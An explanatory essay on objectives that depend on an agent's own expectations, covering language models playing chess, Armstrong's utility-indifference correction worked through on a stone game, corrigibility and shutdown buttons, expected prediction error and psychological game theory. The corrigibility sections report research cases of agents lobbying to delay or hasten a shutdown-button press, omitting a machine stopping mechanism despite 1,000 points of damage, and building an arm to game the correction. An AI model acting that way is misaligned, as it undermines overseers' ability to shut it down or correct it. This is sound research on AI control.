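Lu, Schwartz and Givigi (2011) note that the 1999 guarantee covers a single agent. But the cancellation also works in a game with an opponent. Whatever policy Black follows, the bonuses change White's total by the same amount in every play from a given position, so White's best responses stay the same.

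A potential can speed up learning without changing the goal. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that a learner with these bonuses makes the same updates as one without them that uses the potential as its first estimate of how good each state is. A designer who believes a queen is worth nine points can therefore give a program this belief as a starting guess, which the results of games can correct.

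### Language models with and without search

Language models can also play board games, but unlike AlphaZero, they are usually trained to predict the moves in recorded games, whether or not those moves helped to win (*Mixture of Masters*, 2026).

In *Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models*, Schultz, Adamek and colleagues (2024) at Google DeepMind trained a model with 2.7 billion parameters on text records of four games. For each position, the model had to list good moves and predict how likely each was to win, according to a strong engine for that game. They compared the model's play with and without a Monte Carlo tree search. In chess, the model itself kept track of the board, the legal moves and whether the game had ended during the search.

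A smaller comparison comes from *CHSM8* (2026), which tested ChessLFM, another chess model, with and without its own search.

| Model and game | Rating without search | Rating with search |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DeepMind's model, chess | 2923 | 3209, with 2,000 simulations per move |
| DeepMind's model, Connect Four | 98 | 499, with 1,000 simulations |
| DeepMind's model, Hex | 713 | 1048, with 500 simulations |
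| ChessLFM, chess | 1687 | 2001, taking about 30 times as long per move |

Search made the same model stronger in every case. The scales differ between rows, so only the gains are comparable, and only roughly. In Connect Four and Hex, the version without search also used a cruder method of turning the model's predictions into a move. In chess, that method made it 48 points weaker.

Good estimates were not always enough to finish a game. In a winning position, many moves can have an estimated winning chance near 100%, so a player that chooses moves only by these estimates may move its pieces aimlessly and never give checkmate. Schultz and colleagues dealt with this by also training the model to predict the engine's chosen move.

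Another version of the model was trained to write out a small search tree as text before moving, and it played better when it wrote larger trees. A model can therefore search without a separate search program, which makes it hard to say how much a general-purpose language model searches when it reasons in text.

Until recently, general-purpose language models were weak at chess. *LLM CHESS* (Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues, 2025) had each model play 30 games against an opponent that moved at random. The models could ask for the current board and a list of legal moves. Models trained to reason at length before answering won 45.4% of their games on average. The others won 0.7%, mostly because they failed to follow the instructions for making a move. Against a chess engine, OpenAI's o3, on its low reasoning setting, earned a rating of about 758.

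Newer models are much stronger. ChessBench LLM's *LLMs ranked by Lichess Classical rating*, which changes as models play more games, rates GPT-6 Astra at 1996 after 61 games, with a likely range of 1895 to 2096. It rates Gemini 4 Argon at 2124, but after only six games, with a likely range of 1845 to 2403. These ratings use a different scale from o3's, but that probably explains only part of the improvement.

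QUEEN, a model with four billion parameters, chooses chess moves without a separate search. It combines a small language model with a neural network from Leela Chess Zero, which supplies information about the position, and then writes an explanation and a move. *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen, 2026) reports a rating of 2697 for QUEEN, compared with 2201 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 2071 for GPT-5.6 Sol in the same tests.

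QUEEN's training did use search. In each round, the model explained a position and the positions after three promising moves. Another language model combined these explanations into a better explanation of the original position, and QUEEN trained on the result. Stockfish helped remove bad moves. Over seven rounds, QUEEN's rating rose from 1782 to 2697, with one temporary fall. Search again improved the learned estimates, but much of the checking that AlphaZero gets from final results came from Stockfish's evaluations.

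The chess network is essential to QUEEN. Novaknown's *Princeton's Grandmaster Chess 'Language Model' Rates 514 Elo Once Its Chess Engine* (2026) gives the network's own rating as 2987, almost 300 points above the complete model's 2697. Its headline comparison of 2697 with 514, the rating without the network, is misleading because Bhaskar and colleagues removed the network only from the first version, which was rated 1782 with it. They also gave a rating of 514 to another model, C1-4B, for losing all 32 of its games, so the figure is a poor measure of how weak a player is. *CHSM8* rated C1-4B at about 1110.

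QUEEN's rating is uncertain too. *CHSM8* put it at 2354 over 200 games, 343 points below the original figure, which came from 32 games. By the method that Kolasani and colleagues use, the margin of error for 32 games is at least 120 points either way, and the two ratings also come from games against different opponents. A rating against one opponent may not predict results against others. For example, ChessLFM with search was rated 2001 against Stockfish but lost its match against a CHSM8 model rated only 1890.

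## What changes when the objective contains the agent's own expected utility?

AlphaZero's predictions are not part of its goal, but some objectives do include the agent's own estimate of how well it will do. One such objective started an argument on the forum LessWrong in February 2012. *Trapping AIs via utility indifference* (Armstrong, 2012) described a way to stop a program from caring about a chosen event, as part of a scheme for controlling AI systems. A commenter, Dmytry, asked how the method would work for a chess program.

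### A program that doesn't care about its third move

Dmytry's imaginary chess program scores a win as 1, a draw as 0 and a loss as -1. It can't search to the end of the game, so it chooses moves to get ahead in material about ten moves later. He asked Armstrong to make it leave its queen under attack early in the game, without removing its goal of winning.

Armstrong proposed giving the program a bonus equal to the difference between the expected results of its two choices. Suppose it expects an average result of 0.3 if it moves the queen and -0.6 if it doesn't. It then gets a one-off bonus of 0.9 for leaving the queen where it is, which makes both choices worth 0.3. Later events don't affect the bonus, so the program keeps trying to win.

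He then gave a formula for a program that should be indifferent to its third move. Choose a default third move A, and let Z be the third move the program actually plays. Replace its utility U with

V = U - EU(Z) + EU(A),

where EU(Z) and EU(A) are the expected utilities of the two moves under U. Whatever the program plays, V averages EU(Z) - EU(Z) + EU(A), which is EU(A). No third move is better than any other.

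Dmytry objected that V feeds the program's own conclusions about its moves back into its objective, which he called "ill defined in a screwy self referential way". He contrasted this with the rules of chess, which he could write as Python code that takes a board position and returns the legal moves or, if the game is over, the result. Armstrong replied that V was "perfectly well defined without any reference to the AI". He said the only self-reference was the usual one in planning, where an agent has to predict its own later moves.

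Dmytry also argued that no practical program computes EU(Z), because it would take too much computing power. A good program analyses the rules and the final scores, works out a strategy such as winning material, and follows it. Armstrong answered that a program could also maximise V without computing EU(Z), by playing three random moves and then going for material. When Dmytry asked why that would be better than going for material from the start, Armstrong said it wouldn't be. The difference would show only if the program also had a goal outside the game, because it would then accept any early move in exchange for a small gain towards that goal.

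His shortcut goes further than his formula, which covers only the third move. Before that move, V averages EU(A) in whatever position the program has reached, so the program still has a reason to use its first two moves to reach a position where A works well. Making all three moves irrelevant would require a correction for each.

### The same win with two scores

The stone game, in which players take two or three stones at a time, is small enough to test what Dmytry and Armstrong said. The agent moves first from seven stones, and its default is to take three. Its opponent always chooses the reply that is worst for the agent.

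If the agent takes three, four stones remain. The opponent takes three of them and the game is a draw, so EU(A) is 0 however well the agent plays.

If the agent takes two, five stones remain, and the opponent can leave it with three or two. A perfect player wins in both cases, so it values taking two at 1. Now consider an agent that makes all its later moves at random. With two stones left it has to take both, which wins. With three left, it wins half the time and draws half the time. The opponent therefore leaves three, and the agent values taking two at 0.5. (An earlier table implied 0.75, because the opponent there also moved at random.)

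Suppose both agents happen to win in the same way. The agent takes two, the opponent takes two, and the agent takes the last three. U is 1 for both, but V is

- 1 - 1 + 0 = 0 for the perfect player
- 1 - 0.5 + 0 = 0.5 for the agent that moves at random.

V therefore fails the replacement test. Adding the history to the state doesn't help, since the two histories are identical. Dmytry was right that code which looks only at the final board can't compute V. A function that does compute it needs more information:

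```python
def later(state, policy):
    if terminal(state):
        return score(state, "first")
    if state[1] == "second":
        return min(later(result(state, k), policy)
                   for k in legal(state))
    return sum(p * later(result(state, k), policy)
               for k, p in policy(state).items())

def compensated(start, move, final, policy):
    return (score(final, "first")
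            - later(result(start, move), policy)
            + later(result(start, 3), policy))
```

`policy(state)` lists the agent's moves with their probabilities, and `later` computes the agent's average result from a given state. Unlike `score`, the new function also needs the starting state, the agent's first move and the agent's policy.

Dmytry was wrong to call V ill defined, though. Once the policy is known, `compensated` returns exactly one number.

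### Naming a reference policy

Armstrong's claim becomes true if V always uses the same named policy to calculate both expectations, whoever is playing. If that policy is perfect play, taking two is always worth 1, and any agent that takes two and wins gets a V of 0.

This makes V a fixed function of the history, but not of the final position alone. If the agent takes three and the opponent mistakenly takes two, the agent can win with a V of 1. So the state has to include the agent's first move, which at most doubles the number of states.

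The disadvantage is that V no longer makes every agent indifferent. The average V for each first move is:

| Agent's later play | Reference policy in V | Take two | Take three |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Perfect | Perfect | 0 | 0 |
| Random | Random | 0 | 0 |
| Random | Perfect | -0.5 | 0 |
| Perfect | Random | 0.5 | 0 |

If the reference policy is perfect play, the formula deducts the value of skill the random agent doesn't have, so that agent prefers to take three. No single reference policy can make both agents indifferent, because the correction would have to equal both 1 and 0.5. In this game, V can be independent of the agent or make any agent indifferent, but not both.

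Armstrong may have been thinking of an ideal agent. If the agent always plays perfectly, its own policy and the reference policy give the same values, so the problem disappears.

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, include the policy in the definition of the objective. Their agent maximises one reward up to a certain time and a different one afterwards. At the change, it receives a correction equal to what it could have received under the old reward minus what it will receive under the new one. The general definition includes a policy for each of these two terms. When the second term uses the agent's own policy, they call the resulting objective a "pseudo-reward".

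### Playing badly for free

Using the agent's own policy has another odd effect. Suppose that before the game, someone offers a perfect player 0.1 points to play at random after taking two. The player refuses under U, because random play would lower its average result by 0.5. It accepts under V, because random play would also lower EU(Z) by 0.5, so it loses nothing and keeps the 0.1.

Now suppose the offer comes after the agent has taken two stones, when three remain and its correction is settled. The agent would lose 0.5 by playing at random, and nothing would make up for the loss, so it refuses. It would accept the offer in advance but refuse it when the time came, much like the person who planned to gamble on 4,000 and then took the certain 3,000.

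*Utility indifference*, an article in the online encyclopedia Arbital, describes the general problem and credits it to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Benja Fallenstein. If an agent keeps recalculating its correction, it may disapprove of the corrections it will use in the future. If it includes those corrections in its plans, it earns a larger bonus by performing badly later.

With a fixed reference policy, neither happens in the stone game. The agent loses 0.5 by playing at random after taking two stones, whether it decides to do this before the game or during it.

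### Why the calculation doesn't go in circles

V seems to require a circular calculation when it uses the agent's own policy. The score depends on how the agent will play, and how the agent will play depends on the score. But in the Python code, `compensated` calls `later`, `later` calls `score`, and neither of those calls `compensated`. For an agent that plays as well as it can, the calculation goes in this order:

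1. Work out how the agent plays after its first move. By then the correction is a fixed number, which changes the score of every ending by the same amount, so the agent plays exactly as it would under U.
2. Use that later play to calculate the expected utility of taking two and of taking three.
3. Calculate V.

The correction depends only on play after the move, which backward induction has already worked out. The same approach works for an objective such as "result minus the value of the starting pile", if "value" means the value under the ordinary score. The program has to solve the ordinary game before it can score the altered one.

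Corrections to several moves can also be calculated from the last to the first, but the result then depends on how the agent breaks ties. Suppose V also makes the agent indifferent to its second move, so that with three stones left it doesn't mind whether it takes three and wins or takes two and draws. Under U, the expected utility of its first move is 1 if it would choose the win and 0 if it would choose the draw. A complete definition therefore needs a rule for breaking ties, much as the ultimatum game needed one for player 2.

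Dmytry's objection still holds for the amount of computation V requires. In chess, finding EU(Z) exactly under perfect play means solving the game from the position after the third move, which nobody can do. In an ending with seven pieces, a program could look up both values in a tablebase. To estimate the values under its own policy, it could play out games from each position, and 10,000 games would give an average accurate to about 0.02. The ordinary score depends only on the final position.

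### The general formula

Two years before the exchange, *Utility indifference* (Armstrong, 2010) gave the correction for any event with two possible outcomes, such as a coin toss. Let X be the event, with outcomes 1 and 0, and let E be a set of possible worlds that have the same history up to X. E1 contains the worlds in E where X is 1, and E0 contains those where X is 0. For any set of worlds S, let U(S) be the probability-weighted average utility of the worlds in S.

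The new utility *v* is the same as the old utility *u* in every world where X is 0 or never happens. In worlds where X is 1,

v = u - U(E1) + U(E0).

Over the worlds in E1, *u* averages U(E1) and the other two terms of *v* are constant, so *v* averages U(E1) - U(E1) + U(E0) = U(E0). Over the worlds in E0, *v* equals *u*, so it also averages U(E0). The agent therefore expects the same *v* from both outcomes and has no reason to make either more likely.

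Suppose heads leads to a utility of 8 or 2 with equal probability, while tails leads to an average utility of 3. Heads averages 5, so the correction subtracts 2 from the utility of every world where the coin lands heads. Heads then leads to 6 or 0, which averages 3. The good result after heads is still 6 points better than the bad one, so an agent that sees heads tries as hard as before to get the good result.

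The formula is undefined if the agent becomes certain that X will be 1, because the worlds in E0 then have a total probability of zero and calculating their average means dividing zero by zero. Armstrong recommended choosing an event like a quantum measurement, whose probability doesn't change. The stone game avoids this problem because its rules determine what would follow any legal move, including moves the agent is certain not to make.

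### Correcting for a button

*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) studies the correction in a three-step model in which an agent acts, people either press a shutdown button or don't, and the agent acts again. The agent should maximise U_N if nobody presses the button and U_S, which rewards shutting down, if somebody does.

Switching an agent's objective when people press a button gives the agent a reason to influence the button, unless both cases are worth the same to it. *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (Holtman, 2019) shows how exact the balance has to be. In its simulation, an agent runs a car factory. A petrol car earns 2 points until people press the button and -2 afterwards, while an electric car earns 1 throughout. At each step, the agent can build ten cars, or build nine and lobby people to press the button earlier or later.

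With these rewards, the agent lobbied to delay the button press. Holtman then varied the number of points an electric car earned after the press. The agent still lobbied for delay at 1.5 points, but lobbied for an earlier press at 2.5. In the cases he tried, it left the decision alone only at exactly 2 points.

Soares and colleagues replace this hand-tuning with a correction. If people press the button, the agent gets U_S plus

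f(a) = E[U_N | not pressed, a] - E[U_S | pressed, a],

where *a* is the agent's first action and each E is an average under the stated condition. The sum again averages E[U_N | not pressed, a], the same as when nobody presses the button.

They point out that the definition looks circular, because *f* depends on the agent's second action, which depends on an objective that contains *f*. Their solution is the same one that works for the stones. The correction is the same for every second action, so it can't affect which one is best. They add that in a longer process, the agent needs a bonus and a penalty for every partial history.

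When people press the button, Holtman's agent itself calculates the correction as the difference between two values of play from that moment on. It stopped lobbying at all five levels of lobbying power for which he reports a comparison.

### Damage that costs nothing

The correction makes the agent choose its first action as if it were certain that nobody would press the button. Soares and colleagues prove that this can make it ignore any amount of damage in the other case. In their example, an agent on a building site writes software for heavy machinery, and it can choose whether the machines will stop when someone presses the button. Suppose that leaving out the stopping mechanism saves a little effort:

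| | Machines stop | Machines don't stop |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average U_N if nobody presses | 10 | 10.01 |
| Average U_S if somebody presses | 0 | -1000 |
| Correction | 10 | 1010.01 |
| Total if somebody presses | 10 | 10.01 |

The agent leaves the mechanism out to gain 0.01 points. The 1,000 points of damage don't count, because the correction rises by the same amount. For the same reason, the perfect player lost nothing by agreeing to play badly.

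Holtman argues that this result comes partly from a model in which nothing can change the agent's objective. In his simulation the objective is part of the world, so the agent usually has a reason to protect it. But one agent gave up its correction in exchange for six extra petrol cars.

The correction can also reward an agent for making the button press depend on a bad outcome. Soares and colleagues describe an agent that gets 10 points under U_N if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. If the agent only watches, it expects 5 points. It could instead build an arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only after heads, so the average of U_N when the button is unpressed is 10. The correction credits the agent as if it had got 10 points after tails too, so the agent builds the arm, even though the coin is no more likely to land heads.

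This happens because the formula averages over the cases where nobody pressed the button, and the arm has removed the unlucky ones. The correction could instead use what the agent would have received if the coin had landed the same way and nobody had pressed the button. After tails that is 0, so building the arm would be worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5, the same as watching. Soares and colleagues thought this kind of reasoning might help, but left the details to later work. Arbital describes a proposal along these lines by Chris Olah and Jessica Taylor, along with a suspicion that it could make an agent treat the actual world as nearly impossible.

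In the stone game, EU(Z) and EU(A) are both calculated from the same starting pile of seven stones, so the agent can't improve the comparison by leaving out unlucky cases.

Soares and colleagues concluded that the correction didn't meet all five of their requirements for *corrigibility*, meaning that an AI system accepts being corrected. Researchers still use those requirements, and Nayebi (2026) restates them as a definition.

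### Rewarding an agent for beating its own estimate

Armstrong subtracts an expectation to make the agent indifferent to a choice, while Gershman subtracts one in his objective, *expected prediction error*, to make the agent look for goals it has underestimated.

Let R(s) be the reward in state *s*. Let *w*(s) be the true value of the state under the agent's policy, with a discount factor γ below 1. Let ŵ(s) be the agent's estimate of that value. The *prediction error* at step *t* is

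δ_t = R(s_t) + γŵ(s_{t+1}) - ŵ(s_t).

Suppose an agent moves from a state it values at 0.5 to one it values at 0.8 and gets no reward for the move. Ignoring discounting, its prediction error is 0.3, because it now expects more future reward than it did.

Gershman's objective is the average of δ_0 + γδ_1 + γ²δ_2 and so on. Written out, the sum is

[R(s_0) + γŵ(s_1) - ŵ(s_0)] + γ[R(s_1) + γŵ(s_2) - ŵ(s_1)] + ...

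The later estimates cancel, as the potentials did in reward shaping, so only the rewards and the first estimate remain, provided the estimates stay within a limited range. The rewards average *w*(s_0), so the expected prediction error is

w(s_0) - ŵ(s_0),

the true value minus the estimated value.

For a fixed goal and starting state, the objective is therefore the ordinary value minus a constant, and the best policy is the same as before. The agent's choices differ when it compares goals, because it has a separate estimate for each:

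| Goal | True value | Estimated value | Expected prediction error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Familiar | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
| New | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

An agent that maximises value chooses the familiar goal, and Gershman's agent chooses the new one. Once practice raises its estimate for the new goal to 0.6, that goal has no advantage either, and the agent looks for something else. An agent with the same abilities but accurate estimates would have had no preference between the two goals.

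Gershman writes that the agent won't try to reach states it already knows are valuable. His formula implies this when the agent is choosing a goal, but not when it is pursuing one. If the agent's value estimate equals the best achievable value, the best policy has an expected prediction error of 0 and every worse policy has a negative expected error, so an agent with a fixed goal still does its best to reach it.

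To keep the agent interested in value after it has learned everything, Gershman also considers a mixture,

αw + (1 - α)(w - ŵ) = w - (1 - α)ŵ,

where α is between 0 and 1. With α at 0.2, the new goal scores 0.28 and the familiar one 0.18. After practice, the new goal scores only 0.12, and the agent returns to the familiar one.

### Keeping the estimate still

The cancellation works only if ŵ stays the same throughout the sum. A learning agent normally adjusts its estimates as it goes, so Gershman assumes that the agent freezes them, or changes them slowly, while it calculates the errors.

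Suppose an agent walks from state *x* to state *y* and back, with no rewards and no discounting. It values *x* at 0 and *y* at 1. If its estimates stay fixed, it gains 1 on the way out and loses 1 on the way back, for a total of 0. But if its estimate for *y* drops to 0 after it arrives, it loses nothing on the way back and ends up with 1. An agent that could control its own estimates could score points by valuing *y* highly on the way there and lowering its estimate to 0 once it arrived.

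Many learning algorithms use prediction errors without this risk, because the errors guide the learning but aren't the goal. When the estimates are accurate, an action's average prediction error is its *advantage*, which measures how much better the action is than the agent's usual behaviour in that state. An algorithm can make actions with a high advantage more likely. Subtracting the state's value reduces the noise in learning, and it doesn't change which actions are best because it affects every action in that state equally.

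Gershman also uses his formula to explain why animals sometimes seek information they can't use. In a 1974 experiment, pigeons chose between food every time and food half the time. They preferred food half the time if a coloured light told them in advance whether it was coming. Gershman suggests that the pigeons underestimated the value of that option, so they could expect a pleasant surprise. The experiment didn't measure the pigeons' estimates, so it can't show whether he is right.

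### When the correction is wrong

Gershman doesn't discuss Armstrong's formula, but an error in the estimate of EU(Z) gives V the same form as expected prediction error. Write Ê(Z) and Ê(A) for the agent's estimates of the two expected utilities. If it plays Z, then V averages

EU(Z) - Ê(Z) + Ê(A).

The last term is the same for each possible third move, so these moves differ only in EU(Z) - Ê(Z), the true value minus the estimated value.

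Suppose an agent in the stone game used to play its later moves at random. It has since learned to play perfectly, but it still estimates the value of taking two stones at 0.5. Taking two now gives it an average V of 1 - 0.5 + 0 = 0.5, while taking three gives it 0, so it is no longer indifferent between them.

The agent can't discover this by planning with its own estimates, because they make every first move look equally good. But if it plays many games and averages the V it receives, it learns to prefer taking two. Once it corrects its estimate to 1, the preference disappears, just as Gershman's agent loses interest in a goal that no longer surprises it.

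This makes Dmytry's practical objection more serious. A chess program can only estimate EU(Z), and its errors will differ from move to move. In ordinary chess, a bad estimate can make the program choose a bad move, but checkmate is still worth 1, whereas with V the bad estimate also changes what checkmate is worth.

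## What changes when payoffs depend on what the players expect?

In the stone game with Armstrong's correction, a program could score the agent's opening move by first working out how the agent would play afterward. The program can't do this if a payoff depends on how likely the agent was to make the move it is now choosing.

Suppose Clara walks home either along the river or through the park, and she likes to surprise herself. Her payoff from each route is 1 minus the probability she assigned beforehand to taking it. If she was certain she would take the river, her payoff is 0 for the river and 1 for the park, so she wants to switch to the park. If she was certain she would take the park, she wants to switch to the river.

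Now suppose she takes the river with probability *p*. Her payoff is then 1 - *p* for the river and *p* for the park. She is willing to take either route only if the two payoffs are equal, so the only self-consistent policy is to take each route half the time.

This can't happen when each outcome has a fixed payoff. If the river were always worth 0.4 and the park 0.6, planning to take the park would not make it worth less. Any finite list of fixed payoffs has a maximum, so Clara would always have at least one definite choice that she could plan and then carry out.

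### Psychological games

*Psychological Games and Sequential Rationality* (Geanakoplos, Pearce and Stacchetti, 1989) introduced a theory of games whose payoffs depend on what the players expect. A survey of the field, *Belief-Dependent Motivations and Psychological Game Theory* (Battigalli and Dufwenberg, 2020), quotes the 1989 paper's opening example, in which one person can send another flowers or chocolates. The recipient likes both equally, but the sender enjoys surprising the recipient and so sends whichever gift they think less likely. If the recipient's expectations are correct, the sender must choose each gift half the time.

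In a *psychological game*, player *i*'s payoff is u_i(*z*, μ_i), where *z* is the terminal history and μ_i describes the player's beliefs before play starts. These include beliefs about what the others will do, about what the others believe, and so on. In equilibrium, each player's strategy is best given these beliefs, and all the beliefs are correct.

The 1989 paper also contains the Bravery Game, which Battigalli and Dufwenberg (2009), in *Dynamic psychological games*, present in a slightly modified form. Bob can act boldly or timidly while Ann watches. Let α be the probability that Ann gives to his acting boldly. Bob gets 2 - α if he is bold and 3(1 - α) if he is timid:

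| Ann's probability for "bold" | Bob's payoff if bold | Bob's payoff if timid |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 2 | 3 |
| 1/4 | 1.75 | 2.25 |
| 1/2 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 3/4 | 1.25 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

Bob does best by being timid if Ann expects him to be timid, and by being bold if she expects him to be bold. Either expectation can therefore be correct. There is a third equilibrium at α = 1/2, where Bob is indifferent between the two.

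Bob gets 3 in the timid equilibrium and only 1 in the bold one, but he can't move from one to the other just by acting differently. If he is timid when Ann expects him to be bold, he gets 0.

In an ordinary game where only Bob moves, these three could not be the only equilibria. If bold and timid were both best choices, they would have the same payoff, so every mixture of them would also be an equilibrium.

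### Why working backwards can fail

In a psychological game, the last player to move may have no fixed scores to compare, so backward induction has nowhere to start.

An example in the survey uses Dufwenberg and Kirchsteiger's theory of reciprocity, in which people want to return kindness for kindness and harm for harm. Player 1 can stay or reach. If player 1 stays, player 2 gets a payoff of 5. If player 1 reaches, player 2 can either take, in which case player 2 gets 9 and player 1 gets 1, or give, which reverses these amounts.

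The theory measures a move's kindness as the payoff the other player can expect from it minus the midpoint of what the mover could have given them. If player 1 assigned probability *p* to player 2 taking, reaching has a kindness of 4*p* - 2, so it was generous if player 1 expected player 2 to take the 9 and selfish if player 1 expected to receive it. Taking has a kindness of -4 and giving a kindness of 4.

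Player 2's utility is the material payoff plus the product of the two players' kindness, multiplied by a number for how much player 2 cares about reciprocity. If that number is 1, the last move is worth:

- 9 - 4(4*p* - 2) = 17 - 16*p* for taking
- 1 + 4(4*p* - 2) = 16*p* - 7 for giving.

If player 1 was certain that player 2 would take, player 2 gets 1 from taking and 9 from giving, and so gives. Player 2 takes if player 1 was certain that player 2 would give, because taking is then worth 17 and giving is worth -7. Player 1's expectation is correct only if it is that player 2 will take with probability 3/4. A planner can't find that probability by looking at the final position, even though player 2's move is the last.

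Backward induction is still useful for checking a guess about the players' beliefs. Battigalli and Dufwenberg show that if payoffs depend only on the terminal history and the players' beliefs, fixing those beliefs turns the psychological game into an ordinary one. A program can solve the ordinary game by working backwards and then check whether the players would behave as the beliefs predict. If they would, it has found an equilibrium. Otherwise, it has to try different beliefs. At least one equilibrium always exists if the game is finite and payoffs change continuously with beliefs.

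### Learning from a move

The 1989 theory lets payoffs depend only on the beliefs players hold before the game. Battigalli and Dufwenberg's 2009 version also lets them depend on beliefs that change during play, other players' beliefs, and other players' plans.

A trust game illustrates why changing beliefs matter. Ann can end the game with 1 for each player or trust Bob. If she trusts him, he can share, which gives them 2 each, or grab 4 and leave her with nothing. Bob feels guilty if he disappoints her, so grabbing is worth only 4 - 5β to him, where β is his estimate of how likely Ann thought he was to share. He shares if β is above 2/5.

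This game has three equilibria. In one, Ann trusts Bob and he shares. In another, she doesn't trust him because he would grab. In the third, she expects him to share with probability 2/5, which is too low for her to trust him.

Bob can learn about Ann's expectations from being trusted, though. Trusting gives Ann an average of 2α, where α is her probability that he will share, and not trusting gives her 1, so it makes sense to trust him only if α is at least 1/2. If Bob works this out, he sets β, his estimate of α, to at least 1/2. Grabbing is then worth at most 1.5 to him, so he shares. If Ann expects him to reason this way, she trusts him.

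This argument selects the first equilibrium without assuming that the players' beliefs are correct from the start. But it assumes that Ann knows how guilty Bob would feel, which the 2009 paper concedes may be unrealistic.

### Expecting to buy a pair of shoes

Expectations can affect payoffs even when only one person is involved. Kőszegi and Rabin (2006) proposed in *A Model of Reference-Dependent Preferences* that people judge what they get against what they expected to get, and feel losses more strongly than gains. A plan is a *personal equilibrium* if a person who expects to follow it then prefers to do so.

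Suppose a pair of shoes is worth 60 to a shopper and costs 50. Her total payoff is the ordinary payoff, plus any gain compared with what she expected, minus twice any loss, with shoes and money counted separately.

| | She buys | She doesn't buy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| She expected to buy | 60 - 50 = 10 | 50 - 2 × 60 = -70 |
| She expected not to buy | 10 + 60 - 2 × 50 = -30 | 0 |

If a shopper expected to buy the shoes, going without them feels like a loss of 120, which outweighs the 50 she saves. If she expected to keep her money, paying 50 feels like a loss of 100. In either case she does what she expected to do, so buying and not buying are both personal equilibria. The same is true at any price from 40 to 90.

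At a price of 70, planning to buy the shoes and buying them is worth -10, while planning not to buy them and going home without them is worth 0. A shopper who arrives expecting to buy will still do so, because going home without the shoes would then be worth 70 - 120 = -50.

Kőszegi and Rabin also consider a rule that selects the best personal equilibrium, and another in which expectations adjust to a choice the person can't reverse. Under either rule, this shopper buys only if the price is below 60, as she would if expectations didn't matter.

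Sometimes a person has no definite plan that is self-consistent. The 2020 survey gives a general example in which someone chooses between a certain payoff and a gamble. Suppose the certain payoff is 0.5 and the gamble is a fair coin toss for 2 or nothing. The person doesn't mind getting up to 0.5 less than expected, but they lose 4 points for each point of shortfall beyond that.

- If they plan to take the 0.5, losing the toss would not disappoint them enough to matter. The toss is worth 1 on average, so they prefer it.
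- If they plan to toss the coin, they expect 1. Losing would cost them 4 × 0.5 = 2, so the toss is worth 0 on average. Taking the certain 0.5 would cost them nothing extra, so they prefer that.

Like Clara, this person has to choose each option half the time. They then expect 0.75, and both options are worth 0.5.

A player who cares about her own expectations can also be unable to keep to her best plan. In another game in the 2009 paper, Ann can opt out and get 0, or trust Bob with 4 points. Bob can take 3 and leave her 1, or let her divide the points. She can then split them equally or give him 3 and keep 1.

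Suppose Ann thinks Bob will let her divide the points half the time, and each point of disappointment lowers her payoff by 8. If she plans to split them, she expects 1.5. When Bob takes 3, she gets 1, which is 0.5 less than she expected, so her payoff drops by 4 to -3. This plan is therefore worth 0.5 × (-3) + 0.5 × 2 = -0.5. If she plans to keep only 1, she gets 1 whatever Bob does and is never disappointed. But when Bob does let her divide the points, she will prefer to keep 2. She knows this in advance, so she opts out and gets 0.

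### Guilt in the laboratory

The survey identifies a 2000 study by Dufwenberg and Gneezy as the first experiment designed to test a prediction of psychological game theory. In one version, one player decided how much money to give another. The researchers asked recipients how much they expected and asked givers to guess the recipients' answers, with rewards for accuracy. Givers who thought recipients expected more tended to give more, as they would if guilt motivated them.

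*Promises and Partnership* (Charness and Dufwenberg, 2006) studied whether guilt could explain why promises work. Player 1 could end the game with $5 each or trust player 2. Player 2 could then take $14 and leave player 1 with nothing, or take $10 and give player 1 a five-in-six chance of $12, worth $10 on average.

Suppose player 2 loses half a point for each dollar by which grabbing disappoints player 1. If player 1 expects $5, grabbing is worth 14 - 2.5 = 11.5, so player 2 grabs. If player 1 expects $10, grabbing is worth only 14 - 5 = 9, so player 2 shares. If player 1 believes a promise to share, that can raise the expectation from $5 to $10 and so give player 2 a reason to keep the promise.

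In some sessions, player 2 could send player 1 a written message before play.

| | No messages | Messages from player 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Player 1 trusts | 56% of 45 | 74% of 42 |
| Player 2 chooses to share | 44% of 45 | 67% of 42 |

The difference in sharing is about 22 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 20 points. The experiment is fairly good evidence that messages increase sharing, but it gives only an imprecise estimate of the size of the effect. Players who shared also tended to believe that player 1 expected them to.

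This last result does not show that beliefs caused the sharing, because someone who has already decided to share may assume that other people expect it, which psychologists call a *false consensus* effect. To avoid this problem, Ellingsen, Johannesson and colleagues asked player 1 what they expected and showed the answer to player 2 before player 2 chose. *Testing Guilt Aversion* (2010) reported almost no correlation between these expectations and player 2's generosity.

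Their method also has a weakness. Player 1 did not know that player 2 would see the answer, and player 2 knew this. According to Battigalli and Dufwenberg, player 2 might then have wondered what else the experimenters were hiding.

An average can also hide opposite reactions. Khalmetski, Ockenfels and Werner (2015) found in *Surprising Gifts* that some people gave more to recipients who expected more, while others gave them less. The second group may have enjoyed exceeding low expectations, much as the person with the flowers and chocolates enjoyed causing surprise.

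Promises might also work because people dislike breaking their word, whatever anyone expects. *Why Do People Keep Their Promises?* (Vanberg 2008) separated the two explanations by sometimes giving promise-makers a new partner, who didn't know about the switch and might have received a promise from someone else. About three-quarters of promise-makers shared with their original partner, but only just over half shared with a new partner who had received someone else's promise. Promise-makers thought both kinds of partner expected about the same, so guilt about expectations can't explain the difference.

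Ederer and Stremitzer (2017) instead varied expectations at random, and found that people were more likely to keep a promise when the other person had more reason to rely on it. The two studies are compatible if people care about both their word and the expectations it creates. Di Bartolomeo and colleagues (2019) therefore varied promises and expectations in the same experiment. According to the survey, the dispute is unresolved.

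### Evidence from choices alone

Some experiments test for belief-dependent payoffs without asking anyone what they believe. Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi had people roll a die in private and report a number from 0 to 5, which determined their pay. If everyone reported honestly, each number would come up about 16.7% of the time, and people who cared only about money would always report 5. In the experiment, 35% reported 5 and 25% reported 4.

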